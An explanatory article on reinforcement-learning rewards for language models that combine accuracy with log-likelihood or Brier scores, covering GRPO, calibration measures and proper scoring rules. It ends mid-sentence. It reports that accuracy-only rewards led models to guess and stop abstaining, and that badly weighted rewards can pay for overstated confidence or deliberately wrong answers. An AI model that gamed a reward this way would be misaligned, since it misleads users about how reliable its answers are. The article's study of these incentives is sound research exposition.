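# Training rewards that combine accuracy with log-likelihood, and when they favour confidence over correctness

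## Correct answers, confidence and calibration in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving each of its outputs a numerical score and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the main round of training on text, especially for mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a computer can check. The usual score for such problems is an accuracy reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some researchers add a second term based on the probability the model gave to what turned out to be true, often the logarithm of that probability (the log-likelihood). They aim to train a model that answers correctly and gives a usable estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Some combinations achieve this, but others produce models that express certainty about every answer, or reward a wrong answer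 more than an honest attempt.

### Training by reward

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt therefore yields different responses on different runs, some right and some wrong. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The training program samples several responses to one prompt, scores each, and adjusts the model's parameters to make better responses more likely and worse ones less likely.

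"Better" needs a standard of comparison. The advantage of a response is its reward minus a baseline, the reward that the model typically earns on that prompt. A correct answer to a question that the model nearly always gets right has a small advantage, and a correct answer to one that it usually fails has a large one. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) estimates the baseline with a second neural network, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops the second network and takes the average reward of the sampled group as the baseline. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

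$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the program samples 16 responses and 4 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the correct responses and pushes down the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move any token's probability, and its original form adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that nearly all the responses get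 right or nearly all get wrong.

Under GRPO, only the relative differences between rewards within a group affect training. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, and so does doubling every reward. Some researchers score a wrong answer 0 and others −1, but if a correct answer scores 1 in both cases, the training is the same.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this recipe on a large scale to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions and 16 responses to each question. A fixed rule compared mathematical answers with the key, and test cases checked the programs. Responses in the required format earned a further reward of equal weight. The reward did not depend on how sure the model was of any answer. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on single attempts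 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Ten answers and four measures

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives the probability that each answer is right. Column A of this invented table lists its probabilities. Columns B and C list the probabilities that two other models might give for the same answers.

| Answer | Correct? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
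| 3 | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 6 | yes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 7 | no | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 8 | no | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 9 | yes | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | no | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, here 7 out of 10, or 0.70, for all three models.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers that a calibrated model gives at 70% confidence, 70% are right. A single answer cannot reveal this, because it is either right or wrong, so the standard measure works on groups. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

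$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group and $N$ is the total number of answers. In column A, the five answers at 0.9 are all correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. One of the three at 0.5 is correct, a gap of 0.167, and one of the two at 0.2 is correct, a gap of 0.3. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.167 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16. With groups this small, the result would depend mostly on chance. In practice, researchers use far more answers and usually ten groups of equal width, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) do in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

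The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), averaged over all the answers without grouping them. Lower scores are better. In column A, the five confident correct answers contribute 0.01 each, the three at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each, and the last two contribute 0.64 and 0.04. The sum is 1.48, so the Brier score is 0.148.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The table has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. In column A, answers 1 to 5 each have higher confidence than all three wrong answers, for 15 points. Answer 6 ties with two wrong answers and is higher than one, for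 2 points. Answer 9 is lower than two and ties with one, for half a point. The AUROC is therefore 17.5 / 21 = 0.83, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.148 | 0.210 | 0.300 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

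Model B has the best ECE of the three, but it reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, so its confidences can't help a reader decide which answers to double-check. *CALIBER* (2026) warns of this case, and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same combination of zero ECE and an AUROC of 0.5, which is why both use more than one measure. A model can also have a good AUROC but poor calibration. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every number in column A would leave AUROC at 0.83 but raise ECE from 0.16 to 0.38.

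The Brier score puts A first because it reflects both properties. If a group of answers all carry confidence $c$ and a share $p$ of them is correct, their average squared error is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2.$$

The term $(c-p)^2$ is the calibration error. The term $p(1-p)$ is small when the answers in a group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, which means the confidences have separated right answers from wrong ones well. Model B has no calibration error, but all ten of its answers fall in one mixed group, so its $p(1-p)$ term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

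Model C is as accurate as the others but badly overconfident, because it is as certain of its three wrong answers as of its seven correct ones. Accuracy-only training can produce similar results. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and then asked it how confident it was in its answers. It was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that reported 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores.

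ECE can also improve without any change in how a model expresses doubt. If model C learned to answer nine of the ten questions correctly but still wrote 1.0 every time, including for its one mistake, its ECE would fall to 0.10, below model A's. Comparisons of ECE between models of different accuracy should therefore also report AUROC.

### Three quantities called confidence

The measures above require a confidence value as input. Researchers who train language models use "confidence" for at least three different quantities, and a reward that raises one may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

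Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model reasons for a few lines, answers "Sydney", and writes "70%" beside it. The answer key has "Canberra".

The 70% is the stated confidence, which the model generates as text, token by token, like the answer itself. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, note that it is practical because it takes only a single response and no access to the model's internal probabilities. They also found that it can vary very little. Before the researchers applied any reinforcement learning, three open models from different developers wrote a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses to mathematics problems.

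A second use of the word refers to the probability that the model assigns to "Canberra" after its own reasoning, the reference-answer likelihood. Nobody has to sample an answer to obtain it. The program feeds in the question, the model's reasoning and the correct answer, reads off the probability of each token of that answer, and multiplies them. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, use the logarithm of the product as a reward:

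$$R = \log \pi(a^\star \mid p, z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $p$ the prompt, $z$ the reasoning and $a^\star$ the reference answer. The product shrinks quickly with length. An answer of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.005. *DARL* (2026) calls this quantity the model's "intrinsic confidence in the reference answer". The phrase can mislead, because the model in the example answered Sydney instead, and it could be completely confident in Sydney even when this value is low.

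The word can also refer to how concentrated the model's output distribution is, whatever the truth. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward "self-certainty", which they describe as the model's own confidence. At each token they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's prediction, and then average over the response:

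$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ the response, $|o|$ its length in tokens and $U$ the uniform distribution. With a vocabulary of four words, a prediction of 0.25 for each has a self-certainty of zero. A prediction of 0.97 for one word and 0.01 for each of the others has a self-certainty of about 2.08. This figure is the same whichever word has the 0.97, and the calculation does not use the correct answer. In reviewing earlier work, Kwiatkowski and colleagues use "confidence" both for measures of this kind and for the likelihood of the true answer.

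In the Australian example, the three rewards favour different responses. A reward that scores the stated confidence favours a figure below 70% for "Sydney". A reward based on the likelihood of the reference answer favours reasoning that makes "Canberra" more probable. A self-certainty reward favours any response with sharper predictions, including one that answers "Sydney" without hesitation.

Reading confidence from the token probability of the model's own answer, instead of from the confidence it states, does not help either, because that probability depends heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token probability of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced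 them. The ranking of the answers also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for the stated confidences. Replacing the model's answer with the reference answer in the original prompt lowered the probability by 0.458 on average. Long reasoning adds another problem, because it has usually committed the model to an answer by the time the model writes it, so the probability is high whether or not the reasoning was sound. Damani and colleagues found that the token probability of the final answer ranked answers well on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.72, but had an ECE of 0.36.

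### Why an accuracy reward favours guessing

If a reward scores accuracy alone, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above zero. The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks that rank models by the share of questions they get right. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits this argument against scoring accuracy alone to Kalai and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026). *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning at more length.

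Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 questions on a 100-question test and has a 10% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. If it says it doesn't know the answers to those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it averages a score of 64 with 36 errors. A reward based on accuracy therefore favours guessing, as does a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

GRPO applies this preference within groups of responses. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider a group of two, an abstention and a wrong answer. An accuracy reward gives both the same score, so both have an advantage of zero and the update does not favour the honest one. If a lucky guess is added to the group, it has an advantage of +1.41, and the abstention and the wrong answer have −0.71 each. Under this reward, an abstention's advantage is therefore zero when no response in the group is correct and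 negative when any is, while a guess sometimes has a positive advantage.

The experimental results match the arithmetic. On CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with no documents to consult initially answered 40.1% of questions correctly and 44.5% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 15.4%. After Wei and colleagues trained it with an accuracy-only reward, it answered 42.8% correctly and 57.2% incorrectly, and never abstained. Accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points, while the rate of wrong answers rose by 12.7. *KARL* (2026) reports the same pattern on short factual questions, where accuracy rose and the model stopped abstaining.

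Guessing would do less harm if an honest number stood beside each guess. A user can make good use of an answer marked 10%. But an accuracy reward gives no reason to write 10% instead of 95%. Tan and colleagues describe any reward on stated confidence by two functions: $f(c)$, the reward for a correct answer given at confidence $c$, and $g(c)$, the reward for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

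$$p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c).$$

An accuracy reward has $f(c) = 1$ and $g(c) = 0$ at every confidence, so the expression equals $p$ whatever number the model writes. Damani and colleagues say that such a reward encourages overconfident guessing, but this claim combines two effects of different strength. The reward strictly favours guessing. It favours neither overconfidence nor honesty in the stated number, which is free to drift as training changes the rest of the model.

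To train the stated confidence $c$, the reward for a correct answer, $f(c)$, has to rise with $c$, and the reward for a wrong answer, $g(c)$, has to fall. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the accuracy reward, which gives $f(c) = 1 - (1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -c^2$. A wrong answer then receives a reward of $-0.90$ at 95% confidence and $-0.01$ at 10%. The Brier score and the log score are both proper scoring rules, which means that the expected score is best when the stated probability is the true one.

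## What a log-likelihood reward can tell apart

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what then happened. A model that states confidence $c$ in its answer gives probability $c$ to being right and $1-c$ to being wrong, so the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer are

$$f(c) = \ln c, \qquad g(c) = \ln(1-c).$$

Neither can exceed zero. At 0.9 confidence, a correct answer scores −0.105 and a wrong one −2.303. At 0.5, both score −0.693.

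A proper scoring rule can give other reports the same expected score as the true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if the forecaster's true belief has a higher expected score than any other report. An accuracy reward is proper but not strictly proper, because all reports have the same expected score.

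Some rules that look sensible are not proper at all. Suppose a correct answer earns $c$ and a wrong one earns $1-c$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$pc + (1-p)(1-c) = (1-p) + (2p-1)c,$$

which is a straight line in $c$. Whenever $p$ is above 0.5 the line slopes upwards, so a model that is right 60% of the time earns most by claiming 100%. Gneiting and Raftery warn against this linear score "despite its intuitive appeal". Tan and colleagues report that a recent reward for language models, based on the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, is not proper either.

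### Why the true probability scores best

Under the log score, the expected reward for stating $c$ when the true probability is $p$ is

$$E(c) = p\ln c + (1-p)\ln(1-c).$$

Its derivative is

$$E'(c) = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{1-c} = \frac{p-c}{c(1-c)}.$$

This is positive when $c$ is below $p$ and negative when $c$ is above it, so the expected reward has its only maximum at $c = p$. The log score is therefore strictly proper.

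Subtracting the expected reward for a report $c$ from the expected reward for honesty gives the cost of misreporting:

$$E(p) - E(c) = p\ln\frac{p}{c} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-c}.$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the stated probabilities from the true ones. It is the average of ln(true probability / stated probability) over the outcomes, weighted by the true probabilities. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. If a model is right 25% of the time but gives its answers a 90% probability of being right, the average penalty is 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.9) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.1) = 1.191 per answer.

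Geometrically, the expected reward for a fixed report $c$ is a straight line in $p$. The expected reward for reporting honestly, $p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, is a convex curve, and the line for a report $c$ touches it only at $p = c$. Everywhere else the line is below the curve, and the gap is the expected reward lost by misreporting. Any strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule in the same way, so there are infinitely many such rules, including the Brier score, which comes from a parabola.

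As Damani and colleagues point out, once a model has written its answer, the answer is either right or wrong, and any remaining uncertainty comes from the predictor's limited information or computation. In practice, the "true probability" $p$ is the share of correct answers among the cases that the model cannot tell apart. This share cannot be observed directly, so supervised training on confidence needs an estimate of it as a label. A strictly proper reward needs only the right-or-wrong outcomes, because the average reward over many such cases is highest when the model's stated confidence equals $p$.

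### The lucky guesser

Suppose two models answer the same question correctly, one with a stated confidence of 0.9 and the other with 0.25. Both get an accuracy reward of 1, but their log scores are −0.105 and −1.386. The log score depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer is correct, so this gap doesn't show that the first answer was well-founded and the second lucky. If the second model had also stated 0.9, it would have scored −0.105 too, however poor its reasoning.

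The bluff lowers the score only when the guess is wrong. This table gives the log scores for both reports, with their averages for a guesser who is right 25% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average if right 25% of the time | Average if right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.386 | −0.288 | −0.562 | −1.276 |
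| 0.90 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −1.753 | −0.325 |

The guesser averages −1.753 when it claims 0.9 confidence and −0.562 when it reports its actual 0.25 chance of being right. Claiming 0.9 scores 1.281 more than the honest report on each correct guess and 2.015 less on each wrong one, so it scores higher overall only if more than 61% of the guesses are right. This happens 25% of the time on a single question. Over ten questions, it requires at least seven correct guesses, which has a probability of about 0.35%.

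If a lucky answer and a well-founded one are both correct and stated with the same confidence, they earn the same reward, so the reward for a single correct answer can't show whether it was a guess. The log score separates guessing from knowledge only over many answers, through the penalty on wrong ones.

In GRPO, the penalty acts through the whole group of responses to a question. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct, and half of the correct responses and half of the wrong ones state a confidence of 0.9, while the rest state 0.25. The two overconfident responses that happened to be correct have the largest advantage in the group, +1.10 each, so the update reinforces them. But the six overconfident responses that were wrong have −1.19 each, and their combined effect is larger, so overall the update makes 0.9 less likely and 0.25 more likely.

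In educational testing, Massengill and Shuford's *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (1966) studied the same problem by working out a student's best strategy under six ways of scoring an exam. Plain right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing, as it does in training. The usual "correction for guessing" subtracts $1/(m-1)$ points for each wrong answer to a question with $m$ options. Even with this correction, skipping a question is never better than answering it, and is equally good only when every option seems equally likely. Asking for a probability for each option and scoring it with a strictly proper rule was the only one of the six methods that could reliably distinguish guesses from knowledge.

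Massengill and Shuford also held that students can guess when they have to write their own answers, contrary to the common view. A student who can think of one candidate answer has some confidence $c$ that it is right, and $1-c$ that the right answer is something else. The same applies to a language model that writes an answer and a confidence.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) derived the conditions under which a student with two possible answers scores best only by being honest, and gave a method for generating any number of scoring rules that meet them. They also found that a small modification, which Tan and colleagues describe as a constant bonus for a correct answer, extends the method to answers that students supply themselves. Leonard Savage set out the argument from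 convex curves in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery (2007) gave it a rigorous general form.

*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) describes a midterm graded with the log score. Students in Stanford's introductory graduate course on decision analysis gave a probability to each of four options on 15 questions, and their score was based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to each correct option. Bickel also cites a result by Shuford and colleagues that, when there are more than two possible answers, the log score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the correct one. How a student divides the remaining probability among the wrong options therefore does not affect the score.

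### Log and Brier penalties

The Brier score is negated when used as a reward, giving $-(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. It is also strictly proper, and when there are only two outcomes it ranks any two correct answers, or any two wrong ones, in the same order as the log score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that, among forecasting websites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

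The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Log score | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.250 |
| 0.9 | −2.303 | −0.810 |
| 0.99 | −4.605 | −0.980 |
| 0.999 | −6.908 | −0.998 |
| 1 | −∞ | −1 |

The log penalty has no upper limit, unlike the Brier penalty, which never exceeds 1. In the earlier example of three models answering ten questions, model A, with its varied confidences, has an average log score of −0.444, and model B, which wrote 0.7 every time, has −0.611, so A ranks above B, as it does under the Brier score. But model C, which gave a confidence of 1 to all ten answers and got three wrong, has an average of minus infinity. A single answer marked wrong would have given it the same average, even if the error was in the answer key.

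Anyone who uses the log score in practice therefore needs to set a minimum probability. Robert Winkler, in forecasting experiments published in 1971, treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when calculating the penalty, according to the blog Decision Science News. With this minimum, model C would average −2.07.

The rules also differ in how they treat honest errors of calibration. The expected cost of stating $c$ instead of $p$, which Tan and colleagues call the miscalibration penalty, is $(c-p)^2$ under the Brier score. It depends only on the size of the error. Under the log score, the cost of a small error is approximately

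$$\frac{(c-p)^2}{2p(1-p)},$$

so the same error costs more when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Consider a model that is right 99% of the time and claims 99.9%. It promises one error in a thousand answers and makes ten. The log cost is 0.0141 per answer, about 87 times the cost of overstating a true probability of 50% by the same 0.9 percentage points. The Brier cost is 0.000081 in both cases. Gneiting and Raftery express this difference as a weight on each probability $q$. The weight is uniform for the Brier score and $1/(q(1-q))$ for the log score, which is 4 at $q = 0.5$ and 101 at $q = 0.99$.

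The difference between 99% and 99.9% matters a great deal to a company that acts on thousands of answers without checking them, but it barely changes the Brier score. It matters less for a tutor or a search assistant, whose users mainly need to know which answers are doubtful.

The log score can penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently, even when the errors are the same size. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. Compared with claiming 90%, claiming 99% lowers its expected score by 0.144 per answer, while claiming 81% lowers it by 0.031. A model that cannot estimate its accuracy precisely therefore loses less by erring low when it is usually right, and by erring high when it is usually wrong. Bickel credits Savage with proving that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the Brier score is the only proper rule that always penalises stating $c$ when the truth is $p$ as much as stating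 $p$ when the truth is $c$.

### Rewarding Doubt

In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues trained language models with the log score as the only reward, apart from a penalty for answers in the wrong format. They describe the task as a betting game in which high confidence is a large stake. They say they were the first to optimise this score with reinforcement learning.

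In their method, the model first answers the question, and the training program treats that answer as fixed. The model then writes its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The program checks the answer, computes the reward, and uses it to adjust only how the model generates the confidence. If the model does not follow the required format, it receives −3, well below the worst ordinary reward.

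To avoid infinite penalties, the program limits the confidence to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, which gives the same floor as Winkler's:

$$R = \begin{cases} \ln \tilde{c} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \ln(1-\tilde{c}) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad \tilde{c} = \min(\max(c,\,0.001),\,0.999)$$

It then rescales the reward to run from −1 to 1, without changing which report is best. All reports beyond a given limit earn the same reward, so the model cannot learn to distinguish them. The researchers consider this loss minor, and on their scale only the reports 0 and 10 reach the limits.

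The coarse scale has a larger effect. Before rescaling, a wrong answer scores −2.303 at confidence 9 and −6.908 at confidence 10, while a correct answer scores only 0.104 more at 10 than at 9. Reporting 10 therefore gives a higher expected reward only if the answer has more than a 97.8% probability of being correct. Between about 85.5% and 97.8%, the best report is 9, so a 9 from a well-trained model indicates a probability somewhere in that range rather than exactly 90%.

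Bani-Harouni and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They trained it with PPO and LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each run took seven days on one Nvidia A40 processor. The training questions came from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and an answer counted as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer exceeded a threshold. They repeated the training with four other open models. This table compares each model's results on TriviaQA before and after training.

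| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.026 | 0.677 → 0.879 | 66.6% → 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.533 → 0.148 | 0.598 → 0.907 | 41.9% → 41.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.362 → 0.130 | 0.582 → 0.893 | 52.4% → 52.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.321 → 0.092 | 0.562 → 0.865 | 66.9% → 68.3% |

Before training, Llama 3 8B mostly reported a confidence of 8 or more. Afterwards it used much more of the scale, and its low numbers usually accompanied wrong answers, as the rise in AUROC indicates. It wrote no reasoning, because the prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence. Self-consistency, which generates ten responses and measures how well they agree, was the best of the untrained methods. It had an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821, but required many times as much computation per question.

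The proof that honesty gets the highest reward applies to a model that has fully optimised the reward, and training does not always get that far. The two Llama models came close to perfect calibration on TriviaQA, but the Qwen models were still off by 13 to 15 percentage points on average.

The researchers also trained a probe, a simpler method in which a small separate network reads a model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is correct. On TriviaQA, the probe had a lower ECE than the log-score training for all five models, from 0.015 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.099 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The log-score training had the higher AUROC for every model except Gemma, where the two were almost equal. The probe is a strong alternative if a developer has access to the activations and needs calibrated numbers only for questions like those in the training data.

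Training the model itself had a clearer advantage on new kinds of question. Bani-Harouni and colleagues took the Llama 3 8B model trained on TriviaQA and tested it on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Its ECE was 0.115, compared with 0.448 for the untrained model and 0.210 for the probe, and its AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but ECE did not improve (0.282 before training and 0.293 after). The trained model ranked its answers better, but its confidence was still far from how often it was correct.

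The researchers also trained the model on QAMPARI, where each question has several correct answers, and had it state a confidence for each answer it listed. The ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082 in the main comparison, though a second table gives 0.106 for training and testing in this setting. Accuracy went from 25.5% to 24.8%. A model trained only on single-answer trivia reached an ECE of 0.178 on the same task, so some of the improvement in calibration carried over.

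All of these models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, which the researchers name as a limitation. The results therefore do not show how well the method works on the much larger models in use in late 2026.

The method does not optimise the answers themselves. Accuracy on TriviaQA changed by less than two percentage points in either direction, and for Llama 3 8B it did not change at all. The researchers intended this and present it as evidence that calibration training does not harm performance. But the trained Llama model still gets 37% of the questions wrong, although users can now tell more easily which answers to doubt.

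If the program trained the answers too, the log score alone would not give the model a reason to answer correctly. A model that reports its confidence honestly averages −0.325 if it is right 90% of the time and −0.056 if it is right 1% of the time, so it could score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. Fixing the answers in advance prevents this. A developer who wants to train answers and confidence together has to add a reward for accuracy.

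## Weighting accuracy against the scoring rule

An accuracy reward removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose only if it has enough weight relative to the scoring rule. Equal weighting is enough for the Brier score, but with the unmodified log score, no single weight is enough for every question.

### The composite reward

Damani and colleagues study rewards of the form

$$R = \lambda y - S(c, y).$$

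Here $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ is the stated confidence, and $\lambda$ is the weight on accuracy. $S$ is the scoring rule written as a loss, so lower values are better. The Brier score is already a loss, and the log score becomes one when its sign is reversed.

Other researchers weight the scoring rule instead. Tan and colleagues fix the accuracy reward at 1 and multiply the scoring rule by $k$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1/k$. For example, doubling the weight on a Brier score means $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also weights the Brier term but calls that weight $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ there means less emphasis on accuracy.

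If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$V(c,p) = \lambda p - \bigl[p\,S(c,1) + (1-p)\,S(c,0)\bigr].$$

The accuracy term $\lambda p$ does not contain $c$, so the best confidence is whichever minimises the expected loss in the brackets. For a strictly proper rule that is $c = p$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Changing the weight on the scoring rule does not alter this either. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes, multiplying a proper rule by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves it proper. A bad weight can still reward giving a worse answer, although it cannot reward misstating confidence in a given answer.

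### Which answer earns the most

Suppose a model can think of one answer with a 40% chance of being right and another with a 10% chance. It can also write nonsense, which is certain to be wrong. The developer wants the first answer. Since honest confidence earns the most for any given answer, one can compare the three options by assuming that the model is honest about each. Substituting $c = p$ gives the expected reward of an honestly reported answer:

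$$W(p) = \lambda p - p\,S(p,1) - (1-p)\,S(p,0).$$

The best available answer always earns the most only if $W$ rises with $p$. Its derivative is

$$W'(p) = \lambda - \bigl[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\bigr] - \bigl[p\,S'(p,1) + (1-p)\,S'(p,0)\bigr],$$

where $S'$ is the derivative with respect to the stated confidence. The last bracket is the slope of the expected loss at the honest report. A proper rule has its minimum expected loss at that point, so the slope is zero and

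$$W'(p) = \lambda - \bigl[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\bigr].$$

In the earlier notation, where a correct answer earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one $g(c)$, the marginal reward for accuracy is $f(p) - g(p)$. A small improvement in accuracy turns a few wrong answers into correct ones at almost the same confidence, and each gains the difference between the two rewards.

The accuracy weight must therefore satisfy $\lambda \ge S(p,1) - S(p,0)$ at every $p$. As confidence rises, the loss on a correct answer falls and the loss on a wrong one grows, so the difference is largest at $p = 0$ and it is enough to check the condition there. At zero confidence, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

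Damani and colleagues prove that, for the Brier score with $\lambda = 1$, reporting honest confidence maximizes the expected reward for any answer. They also prove that, among answers reported with honest confidence, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. They extend the theorem to other bounded scoring rules, given a large enough $\lambda$. The formulas for $W$ and $W'$ in their appendix contain sign errors, but their final condition is correct. The spherical score, another proper rule that they list, also needs only $\lambda = 1$.

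### The Brier score at different weights

With equal weights, the expected Brier loss of an honest report is $p(1-p)$, so

$$W(p) = p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

This rises over the whole range. An honest attempt at a question with a 10% chance of success earns 0.01 on average, slightly more than the zero earned by a certain failure.

If the Brier score has twice the weight of accuracy, the result changes to

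$$W(p) = p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. A model with a 25% chance of solving a problem then earns −0.125 on average if it tries and reports its chances honestly. It earns 0 if it writes a wrong answer on purpose and states zero confidence. In general, a Brier weight of $k$ is safe up to $k = 1$. Above that, a certain failure earns more than an honest attempt on every question with $p$ below $1 - 1/k$.

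Equal weighting therefore only just meets the condition, and the slope of $W$ at $p = 0$ is zero. Compared with accuracy alone, the composite reward weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions and strengthens it on easy ones. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875. An accuracy reward alone would add 0.05 in both cases.

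Xuan and colleagues noticed the problem from another direction. With equal weights, the worst reward for a correct answer (0, at zero confidence) is the same as the best reward for a wrong one. They suspected that this overlap made training sensitive to the difficulty of the questions, and in most of their runs equal weighting did reduce accuracy. They tried reducing the Brier weight to one third, which gives

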